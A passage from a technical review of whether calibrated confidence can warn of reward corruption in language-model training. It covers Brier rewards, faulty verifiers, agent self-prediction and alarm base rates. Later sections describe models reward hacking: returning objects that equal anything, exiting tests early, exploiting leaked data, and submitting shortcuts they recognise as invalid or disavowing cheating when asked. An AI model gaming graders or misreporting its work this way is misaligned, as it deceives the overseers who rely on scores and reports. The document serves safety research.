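Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, include the model's stated confidence in its reward. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

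$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The second term is a Brier penalty. A correct answer given with 90 percent confidence receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one receives −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10 percent confidence receives −0.01.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. It also does better by choosing an answer that is 80 percent likely to be right, worth 0.64, than one that is 50 percent likely, worth 0.25. Damani and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration are compatible under this reward, whereas a Brier penalty alone can reward deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence.

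The researchers tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the main task, the model had to combine facts from several paragraphs, but some of the relevant ones had been removed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

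With the correctness reward alone, calibration error equalled the share of wrong answers and AUROC was at chance, as they would be for a model that always claimed 100 percent confidence. Ordinary reward training lowered calibration error on the training task because accuracy rose, but raised it on other tasks, where accuracy barely changed.

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. In a separate mathematics experiment, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7 percent with the penalty and 72.9 percent without it. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34 on the paragraph task.

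The improvement was smaller when confidence was used as an alarm. On the paragraph task, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, while the average probability of the ordinary model's answer tokens reached 0.72. On mathematics, the stated confidence reached 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the token probabilities, but a separate classifier trained to predict errors reached 0.78.

### Separating answers from confidence

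Combining correctness and calibration in one reward may make them interfere. Ma and colleagues prove that the two conflict when an overconfident model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its confidence is 90 percent in the right ones and 80 percent in the wrong ones, for an average of 85 percent. If training shifts 10 percentage points of probability from wrong answers to right ones, accuracy rises to 60 percent, but average confidence also rises, to 86 percent, when it needed to fall.

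However, the gap between confidence and accuracy has fallen from 35 points to 26. The proof assumes that the accuracy confidence should match is fixed, so it accounts for the small rise in confidence but not the larger rise in accuracy. It shows that learning to answer better does not lower confidence, but it does not show that such learning must increase calibration error.

Their method, DCPO, gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reasoning and answer earn the usual correctness reward, and the stated confidence earns

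$$-\,|q - \lambda g - (1-\lambda)y|$$

where $g$ is the share of correct answers in a group of attempts at the same question and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the group's result and the individual one. If six of eight attempts are correct and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. Each reward affects only the tokens in its own part of the response.

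The group result matters because absolute error rewards extreme confidence when the target is a single outcome. If 70 percent of answers are right and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, reporting 100 percent confidence every time gives an average error of 0.30, while reporting 70 percent gives 0.42. Using only the group result as the target avoids this problem, but then right and wrong attempts at the same question have the same target.

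| Training on mathematics | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for separation, since removing it reduced accuracy and doubled calibration error. The case against the combined reward is weaker, because that reward lowered average accuracy by less than one point compared with an ordinary model that also had to state its confidence. On one difficult benchmark, however, it lowered accuracy by 7.2 points.

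Yaldiz and colleagues train a model's reasoning separately from its confidence, which they measure by token probabilities. GRPO trains the reasoning. A second loss trains the probabilities at the decision token, concentrating them on the chosen option when the answer is correct and spreading them over all the options when it is wrong. On the common-sense test, this reduced the smallest model's calibration error from 24.4 to 16.0 percent and left its accuracy at 73.7 percent.

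In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) train a small network, called a probe, to read the model's internal state at several points in its reasoning and estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer. They use these estimates instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The model earns extra reward when the probe's average confidence is higher at promising points than at unpromising ones. In their experiments, changing the weight of a Brier penalty mostly traded accuracy for calibration, a less encouraging result than Damani and colleagues found.

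Wang and colleagues also show that reward training can increase underconfidence. On one mathematics benchmark, GRPO raised the probe's calibration error from 0.132 to 0.203, and the probe was underconfident both times, with a positive calibration error of zero. On a harder benchmark, error rose from 0.155 to 0.195, and all of it was overconfidence.

### Calibration to a faulty verifier

All these methods learn what counts as success from a verifier, a reference answer or human preferences. We can derive the effect of a faulty verifier from the Brier penalty, but this result is mathematical rather than experimental.

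Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier passes every right answer and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The pass rate is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

If the model cannot tell which of its answers the verifier will accept, it minimizes the Brier penalty by always reporting the verifier's acceptance rate, 70 percent, as its confidence. The penalty therefore trains the model to report 70 percent confidence when only 50 percent of its answers are correct. Its calibration error is zero when measured against the verifier's judgments and 0.20 when measured against actual correctness.

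A more capable model may be able to distinguish some answers. Out of 100 answers, 50 are right, 20 are wrong but pass, and 30 are wrong and fail.

| What the model can tell apart | Confidence it learns to state | Brier penalty from the verifier | True calibration error | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% on all | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Right from wrong | 100% on right, 40% on wrong | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1 |
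| Passing from failing | 100% on passing, 0% on failing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The model that can tell right answers from wrong ones would detect the verifier's mistakes perfectly, even though the confidence it states is too high. But the verifier's reward favours the model that predicts those mistakes, because that model receives a lower penalty. It states full confidence in the 20 wrong answers that pass, so the designers cannot use its confidence to separate them from right answers.

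### How different errors change confidence

Real verifiers also reject right answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, represent a verifier by two error rates. If it passes a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of right ones, and its errors are otherwise random, an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right passes with probability

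$$v = f + (1-f-m)p$$

A calibration reward teaches the model to state $v$ instead of $p$. The size and direction of the error depend on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite measurements of two verifiers on the same mathematics benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and passed 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Putting these rates into the formula gives:

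| True chance of being right | Confidence learned from the rule-based checker | Confidence learned from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 39% |
| 50% | 45% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% | 79% |

The rule-based checker would make the model slightly underconfident. The language-model verifier would make it overconfident about answers with less than about a 67 percent chance of being right, especially those least likely to be right. It would make the model underconfident about answers above that threshold.

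Random errors would preserve the order of the confidence scores as long as $f+m$ is below 1. An alarm could still rank answers by risk, but its threshold would need to change. A designer who knew both error rates could also solve the formula for $p$, which turns 70 percent back into 50 percent in the first example. But those rates generally have to come from audits, and they may change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model producing the answers got stronger. If that verifier passed every right answer and the model remained right half the time, the model would learn to state about 92 percent confidence instead of 66 percent.

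Errors that the model can trigger are more serious. Suppose an exploit always passes but is never right, while an honest attempt is right and passes 60 percent of the time. The model would learn to state 100 percent confidence in the exploit and 60 percent in the honest attempt, which reverses their true order. The Brier penalty would also give the model more reason to use the exploit, because an answer with pass rate $v$ earns $v^2$ on average instead of $v$. The exploit's expected reward would stay at 1, while the honest attempt's would fall from 0.6 to 0.36.

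Separating the rewards does not solve this problem. In DCPO, the verifier supplies both the individual result and the group's success rate. If seven of ten attempts pass but only five are right, the group target is still 70 percent rather than the correct 50.

### What experiments with noisy verifiers measured

Experiments have tested how verifier errors affect accuracy much more than how they affect confidence. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and varied $1-f-m$, the verifier's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. The course of training changed sharply as this difference passed through zero. The experiment measured how often the model's programs were right, but not the model's calibration.

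Gupta and Joshi likewise summarise the effects of verifier errors mainly through accuracy, reward and how often models hack the reward. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions. The model still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 75.85 percent it reached with correct rewards.

Its confidence might not have recovered so well under a calibration reward. With 40 percent of rewards reversed, the formula above becomes $v = 0.4 + 0.2p$. A model that was right 72 percent of the time, and had not memorised which questions had reversed rewards, would learn to state about 54 percent confidence on average. Good final accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is still calibrated after noisy training.

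In another experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. A calibration reward based on the same verifier should teach the model to report nearly complete confidence in those answers, but the experiment measured accuracy and didn't test this.

Even studies that measure calibration can have the same problem. In the paragraph task, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference text. A right answer in different words would count as wrong, so their calibration error of 0.03 measures how well the model's confidence predicted exact matches. To test the 70 percent prediction, an experimenter would have to train with a verifier whose error rates are known, then compare stated confidence with both the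 verifier's decisions and trusted labels throughout training. Repeating the test with random errors and with exploitable ones would show whether each kind distorts only the confidence percentages or also the ranking of answers by confidence.

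## Whether confidence falls before a task fails

A confidence signal can warn of a failure only if it changes before the failure happens. Researchers have tested this mostly on language-model agents that do tasks in many steps, such as searching the web or typing commands. They ask the agent for its confidence as it works, then check whether low confidence predicted failure.

All of these studies measure failure with a grader that the researchers meant to be accurate and did not corrupt. They also measure time in steps within a single attempt at a task, whereas the lead time that matters for reward corruption is measured in training steps.

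### Confidence during long searches

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model could search Google and read web pages, using up to 80 tool calls. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online; its Chinese counterpart; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, and a language model compared its answers with reference answers.

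At the end of an attempt, the agent's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, it was 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, it was still below 0.70. Measures based on token probabilities did worse throughout. Combining five measures in a trained classifier did not improve on stated confidence at any point.

The wording of the question could have caused this result. In the main experiment, the agent estimated whether its next step would find useful information, and it could be right about that but still fail the task. The researchers therefore tried two other wordings on one of the models, using BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

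| When the agent gives its confidence | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| In the last field of each tool call | Whether this step will find useful information |
| After its reasoning, before the tool call | Whether the current path will lead to the right answer |
| In a separate call after each step | Whether the current path will lead to the right answer |

All three gave weak predictions early on and much better ones at the end. But the two alternatives are still about the current path, which the agent may abandon.

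Li and colleagues argue that such changes of direction explain the weak early predictions. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95 percent after it found a promising name. An alarm set at 60 percent would have interrupted an attempt that was about to succeed.

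The researchers found that the agent changed direction at least once in 87 percent of BrowseComp attempts, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. Before the last change, its confidence had almost no correlation with success (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This supports their explanation, but the correlation may also have risen because those later steps are closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence.

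Confidence fell before failure, but only slightly and very late. In failed attempts, final confidence was 6 points below its average over the first 70 percent of the attempt, while in successful attempts it was 15 points above that average.

The researchers also measured how well an alarm set at a fixed confidence level would catch failures. About 62 percent of attempts failed. The last column below can be calculated approximately from the other figures.

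| Progress | Alarm if confidence is below | Failures caught | Alarms that were real | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| 50% | 90% | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| 100% | 80% | 46% | 95% | 4% |
| 100% | 90% | 76% | 88% | 17% |

Halfway through, the higher threshold catches nearly every failure by flagging nearly every attempt.

The confidence percentages were far too high. In the calibration test, mean confidence was 77.05 percent at the halfway point, but only 30.77 percent of attempts succeeded. At completion, mean confidence was 64.99 percent and calibration error was 0.3422. That error equals the gap between mean confidence at completion and the success rate, so no confidence bin was underconfident on average. The paper doesn't name the model or benchmark behind these figures, so they may not describe all five models.

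The researchers also compared two ways of using confidence. In one, the agent paused to reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80 percent. In the other, it finished the task, then started over if its final confidence was below 90 percent. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, on both models and all three benchmarks in this comparison.

### When earlier warnings work better

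Confidence predicted failure earlier in coding tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the three models tested had AUROCs between 0.655 and 0.781 halfway through. Commands can change files, so an early mistake may limit what the agent can do later, whereas an unsuccessful web search changes no files. Only half of the coding attempts included a change of direction. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that lasting changes explain the earlier warning.

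An outside observer also predicted failure better than the agent did for most of the attempt. A second model watched one agent's BrowseComp attempts for signs such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, its AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better signal, at 0.933 against 0.806.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The estimates made beforehand used less information but tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the differences were not always statistically significant. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but achieved 22 percent. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration.

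### Useful rankings, inflated percentages

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found similar overconfidence in five models, using three different prompts to elicit confidence. The tests covered simulated shopping, household tasks and copies of real websites. For GPT-5.1, calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and confidence exceeded the success rate with every prompt on every benchmark. Matsnev concludes that the confidence scores are useful for ranking attempts but not as probabilities.

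With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence ranked shopping tasks (AUROC 0.861) and household tasks (0.849) well, but ranked tasks on the website copies worse than chance (0.424). A prompt that kept earlier confidence reports in view raised the AUROC on the website copies to 0.705. Each test used only about 100 tasks.

Differences in attempt length can also produce a high AUROC. On the household tasks, scoring each attempt by the geometric mean of the confidence reported at each step, a common method, gave AUROCs between 0.900 and 0.962. Matsnev then ignored confidence and scored each attempt by 1 divided by its number of steps. This gave AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.991 because failed attempts were longer. An observer learns the full length of an attempt only when it ends, so this score offers no early warning.

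### Training agents to predict their own failures

The agents in these studies had no special training in predicting success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to do so on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The method has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times and states its confidence at every step.
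2. The environment reports whether each attempt completed the task, giving an outcome $Y$ of 1 or 0.
3. Each step earns a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence stated at that step, plus smaller rewards for using the right format and for the spread of the confidence values.
4. Training compares each attempt's outcome, and each step's reward $r$, with the average for the group:

$$A = (Y-\bar Y) + (r-\bar r)$$

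The calibration reward is the Brier penalty from the previous section, applied to the eventual outcome instead of a single answer. A task counts as failed if the environment did not register it as complete.

Hathidara tested four variants of this reward, with one training run each.

| Measure on ALFWorld | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
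| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56 to 66% |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. About 20 percent of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts were longer, so only 5.7 percent of steps came from successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7 percent confidence at every step would have a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054, and an AUROC of 0.5.

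The rise in early AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned to anticipate failure. But it learned to tell which tasks it would probably fail, not which attempts at the same task were going wrong. This would help an operator decide which tasks to hand to a person, but not notice that a particular attempt was failing.

In a second set of text games, the agent got better at comparing attempts at the same task during the first three steps. But a control trained only to use the right format reached an AUROC of 0.517, compared with 0.506 for the agent trained with the calibration reward, so that reward may not have caused the improvement.

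Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, use the model's predictions without rewarding them directly. After the model acts, but before it receives a score, a second prompt asks whether the action will succeed. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, that action has more influence on the next update. The usual training loss $\ell$ becomes

$$(1+\alpha\xi)\,\ell$$

where $\xi$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 1$, a wrong prediction doubles the size of the update.

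On science questions and tool-use tasks, an answer failed if a verifier rejected it. The main measure was the overconfident-failure rate, the share of predicted successes that failed. Early in training, it was between 73 and 78 percent in every version.

| Training method | Final rate, science | Final rate, tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Extra weight on random answers | 33.3% | 36.3% |
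| Extra weight on all failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Extra weight on wrong predictions, $\alpha = 1$ | 23.9% | 33.6% |

Average accuracy rose by one point or less at this setting. The lower overconfident-failure rates don't show that the model learned to recognise its failures. If a model always predicts success, its overconfident-failure rate equals its failure rate, which falls as it answers more questions correctly. In the science experiment, failure made up a small share of the model's predictions throughout training, so more frequent passes may account for much of the improvement.

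The overconfident-failure rate can also fall when the predictions get worse. On a personal-assistant task, where a language model judged success, raising $\alpha$ to 2 cut the rate from 5.3 to 2.5 percent. But the model had moved towards predicting failure almost every time, so an alarm based on its predictions would sound for nearly every attempt. The share of wrong predictions barely changed, from 16.5 to 16.0 percent.

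### Why the results need not transfer to deceptive reward

When an agent cannot find an answer or open a cabinet, it has evidence that something is wrong. Reward hacking may not provide that evidence, because an agent that exploits a faulty grader gets a high score.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a simple example. One hand-written policy hid dirt by standing on it, and another took the dirt to a bin. Over 20 room layouts, the averages were:

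| Policy | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hides dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Takes dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

An agent that predicted its observed reward perfectly would expect almost the same reward from both policies. It could even be more confident about hiding dirt, because that earned exactly 24.0 in every layout, while the honest policy's reward varied slightly.

Training agents on their own outcomes could make the problem worse. As the previous section explained, a calibration reward trains a model to be confident in any exploit that the grader passes. In Hathidara's method, if all six attempts used such an exploit, the term $Y-\bar Y$ would be zero, but the term $r-\bar r$ would still give more credit to the steps with the highest confidence. The agent's confidence could therefore keep rising after the exploit no longer gave any attempt an advantage over the others.

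The method in *Prospective Hindsight* has a similar weakness. If a model suspected that its exploit was wrong and predicted failure, a faulty verifier would still pass the exploit, so the prediction would look mistaken. At $\alpha = 1$, training would then reinforce the exploit twice as strongly as usual. These conclusions follow from the formulas and not from experiments, since neither study used a deceptive grader.

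A brief search found no experiment that tracked confidence, observed return and true return together while an agent learned from a deceptive reward. It did not cover studies that reward a model for agreeing with its own other answers, which may come close to this.

Some experiments cover parts of this test. The self-diagnosis study by Zhang and colleagues tracked trust as rewards went from correct to corrupted to restored, without telling the agent when they changed, but the corruption in that experiment was random. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tracked observed and true reward during language-model training and found that true reward levels off sooner and may then fall.

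*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking will begin, but it does so before training, using earlier reference runs instead of the agent's confidence. It defines the beginning as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the reward. A direct test of whether confidence falls first could use the same definition, although true performance may start to fall well before that step.

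### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time if corruption is rare. Suppose 5 percent of training runs have a corrupted reward, and an alarm sounds in 80 percent of those runs and in 10 percent of the others. These rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted reward | 40 | 10 | 50 |
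| Correct reward | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 30\%$$

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the remaining corrupted runs. With perfect detection and the same false-alarm rate, 34 percent of alarms would be real. With 80 percent detection and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 81 percent of alarms would be real. If only 1 percent of runs were corrupted, 7 percent of the original detector's alarms would be real.

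The same arithmetic applies to the web-search agents. At completion, an alarm at 90 percent confidence caught 76 percent of failures and wrongly flagged about 17 percent of successes. Because most attempts failed, 88 percent of its alarms were real. If only 5 percent of attempts had failed, with the same two rates, about 19 percent of its alarms would have been real.

A second alarm would help if its errors were independent of the first alarm's errors. With the same error rates as the first, both would sound in 32 corrupted runs and about 10 correct ones, so about 77 percent of joint alarms would indicate real corruption. But two measures of the same agent's confidence are unlikely to be independent, because a difficult task with a correct reward could trigger both.

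### What an operator could do

A 30 percent chance of corruption may justify pausing a flagged run to check the grader, but it is too low to justify abandoning every flagged run. If a check uses an amount $a$ of resources and catching a corrupted run early saves an amount $L$, checking is worthwhile when $0.30L$ is greater than $a$.

The operator could save the current model, stop further updates and obtain trusted labels for a random sample of accepted answers. As calculated earlier, 29 labels per run give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error if 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. Checking all 135 flagged runs would take 3,915 labels, compared with 29,000 for all 1,000 runs. If every corrupted run had that error rate, checking the flagged runs would expose about 38 of the 50 corrupted runs. The operator would still need to check some of the 865 unflagged runs, because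 10 of them would also be corrupted.

If the check finds a fault, the operator can correct the grader and return to a model saved before the exploit became common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one way to correct a reward function. The method compares an attempt by the policy that the current reward ranks highest with an attempt by a reference policy, and obtains a label marking the better one. It then fits a correction to the reward using these labels and repeats the process with the corrected reward.

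The operator also needs to check that the intervention worked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a training run as hacking if answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if the model gives correct answers less than half as often as it did before training. It measures the share of runs that count as hacking and how well the trained models perform with the loophole closed. The second measure is necessary because an intervention could stop reward hacking by preventing the model from learning anything.

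## Whether models recognise that they are exploiting a faulty reward

The boat-racing agent learned about races only from the points it earned. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a vast amount of human writing, and it also reads a description of the task. It may be able to tell that a grader rewards the wrong thing, even when it is sure of earning the reward. The inverted-twin argument doesn't rule this out, because this knowledge comes from outside the reward record.

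Suppose a model is asked to write a function that sorts a list, and the tests check whether the output equals the correct list. The model can pass the tests without sorting anything by writing a function that returns an object that counts as equal to everything. Finding out what the model recognises requires answering three separate questions.

| Question | Correct reply for this answer | How to check the model |
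|---|---|---|
| Will it score well? | Yes | Compare its prediction with the grader's decision |
| Is it what the designers wanted? | No | Compare its judgement with a trusted label |
| Will the model say so? | Depends on the model | Compare what it writes unasked with what it says when asked |

A model exploiting a faulty reward might put its chance of passing at 98 percent and its chance of having done the task at 5 percent. For a difficult but honest attempt, it might put both at 40 percent. A low estimate alone doesn't indicate a faulty reward, but a 93-point gap between the two estimates does, and a single confidence percentage can't show that gap.

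### Shortcuts planted in data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, data-analysis tasks with a built-in shortcut. The agents wrote programs to predict a target from a table of numbers. They could score their programs repeatedly on a public test set, and the researchers later scored the final programs on a hidden set where the shortcut didn't work.

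In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device. About 40 percent of the variation in the target came from the row's features, 40 percent from a fixed offset for the entity, and 20 percent from noise. Predicting from the features alone leaves at least 60 percent of the variation unexplained. But every entity in the public test set also had four rows in the training data, so an agent could look up the entity and average its four targets. This leaves 25 percent unexplained, with 20 from noise in the test row and 5 from noise in the average. The hidden set contained new entities, so the lookup was useless there.

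In a second task, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows with identical targets. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

Two language models judged the 1,258 runs, and both classified 681 of them as reward hacking. Gemini 3 Flash then sorted those 681 runs by how much awareness the agents' writing showed.

| Agent | Hacked runs | Presented the shortcut as a success | Questioned its validity | Mentioned only general overfitting | No awareness or no text |
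|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 118 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 132 | 31.1% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 54.5% | 19.3% | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 106 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 108 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 40.7% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95 | 77.9% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 20.6% | 0% | 20.6% | 58.8% |
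| All | 681 | 42.7% | 16.6% | 33.0% | 7.6% |

In 404 runs (59.3 percent), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned its validity. The paper's broader figure of 92.4 percent also counts general worries about overfitting, which come up in almost any machine-learning project.

The 59.3 percent figure overstates how often agents recognised a fault, because most of those runs presented the shortcut as a success. Averaging by entity is a reasonable method if the same users will appear in future data. The agents' instructions also contained a sample log in which one experiment tried averaging the target by group, so an agent that described and recommended the lookup may have believed the designers wanted it. Only the 113 runs that questioned the method (16.6 percent) clearly show an agent distinguishing a high score from a valid result.

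Gemini 3 Flash, which assigned the awareness labels, was also one of the agents under test, and 28 of its 675 labels conflicted with its own explanations. People checked a small sample of the reward-hacking verdicts but none of the awareness labels. The researchers classified awareness only in runs that both judges called hacks, so these figures do not show how well remarks about the shortcut would separate hacked runs from honest ones. An honest agent might also mention the shortcut to explain why it avoided it.

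### What instructions change

In half the runs, the researchers told agents not to rely on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping entities, not to keep any solution that gained from such a shortcut, and to report the problem. The average hacking rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent.

The rule had a larger effect on what the agents wrote. The researchers matched runs on the same data with and without the rule, and found 238 pairs in which the agent hacked both times and awareness labels were available. With the rule, the share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 percent, and the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7 to 26.5 percent. So agents given a rule that described the shortcut could often classify it as invalid and still submit it. An observer who read only the runs without the rule would have underestimated what the agents could recognise.

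In a smaller test, researchers asked four of the agents to mark each of their own experiments as valid, invalid or unsure, and never to keep an invalid one. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3 percent with this requirement and 55.6 percent without it.

Similar behaviour appears outside planted tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task setup. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew the behaviour was not what users intended. METR concludes that the models understood what users wanted but did not share the goal.

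However, a model that disavows a strategy when asked about it may still fail to recognise that it is using that strategy during a task, just as a person can agree that plagiarism is wrong and not notice that a paragraph is too close to its source. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a reward-hacking rate of 80 percent under one original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for only those methods the task's designer likely intended. With few runs, that rise could be due to chance. The instruction may have failed to help because the model knew its method was unintended and used it anyway, or because it never considered whether its method was intended.

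### When recognition appears during training

While BaitBench tested finished models, Beigi and colleagues followed models through training on a faulty grader, which can show when recognition develops. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, to solve competitive programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests it passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes. The model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit the program early, or add a file that changed how the tests ran. A complete suite measured the true reward, and a solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

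The researchers use "proxy reward internalisation" to mean a combination of three abilities: judging whether a solution does the task (correctness self-assessment), predicting whether the grader will accept it (proxy recognition), and working out how a solution could pass while failing the task (exploit reasoning).

At each stage of training, they showed the model the same set of solutions, some honest, some hacked and some simply wrong, and asked one question about each ability. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Because the solutions never changed, any change in the scores had to come from the model, not from the kind of programs it was writing at the time. The combined score is the share of hacked solutions for which the model's replies earned at least 4 on all three abilities.

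| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment crosses its threshold | 27 |
| Proxy recognition crosses its threshold | 47 |
| True pass rate peaks at 0.49 | about 100 |
| Exploit reasoning crosses its threshold | 103 |
| Combined score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins (at least 25 percent of solutions) | 164 |

The combined score predicted sustained hacking about 40 steps in advance. Among models that still looked honest, with hacks making up fewer than 5 percent of their current solutions, the hack rate 20 steps later was 37 percent for those with a high combined score and 5 percent for those with a low one.

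But the true pass rate had started to fall about 24 steps before the combined score reached 0.35, so the lead time measured against that fall is about −24 steps. One reason is that the model first moved to solutions that passed the faulty tests and only some of the complete tests, which hurt true performance without counting as hacks. The other two abilities, judging whether code is correct and whether it will pass, crossed their thresholds well before the decline. But an honest programmer needs them too, so an alarm based on them might also go off in a run with a correct reward.

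The early dates for self-assessment are less impressive given how it was scored. The scale measured how clearly and specifically the model judged a solution, and the judges were told to ignore test results. A detailed claim that a hack was correct could therefore score 5, and the model made such claims early on. At step 40, it called the hacked solutions correct in 82 percent of its reasoning about them and acknowledged that they failed the task in 11 percent. By step 200, the figures were 14 and 74 percent.

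This model developed most of its recognition while training on the faulty reward, rather than in pretraining. A more capable model might recognise the exploit from the start. In the same study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a combined score of 0.10 and hacked the reward 8 percent of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.78 and hacked it about 65 percent of the time.

Direct questions also brought out exploit reasoning that the model had not always written down, and about a third of it was missing from the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. The model was asked whether some mechanism could let the solution pass while failing the task, which may have led it to look for one. Its answers therefore show that it could recognise an exploit when asked, but they do not establish that it considered one while writing the program.

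METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) is more encouraging about written reasoning. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used the clue. But a simple exploit may not need written reasoning. Once a model has learned to return an object that equals anything, it can write the few lines of code without explaining them.

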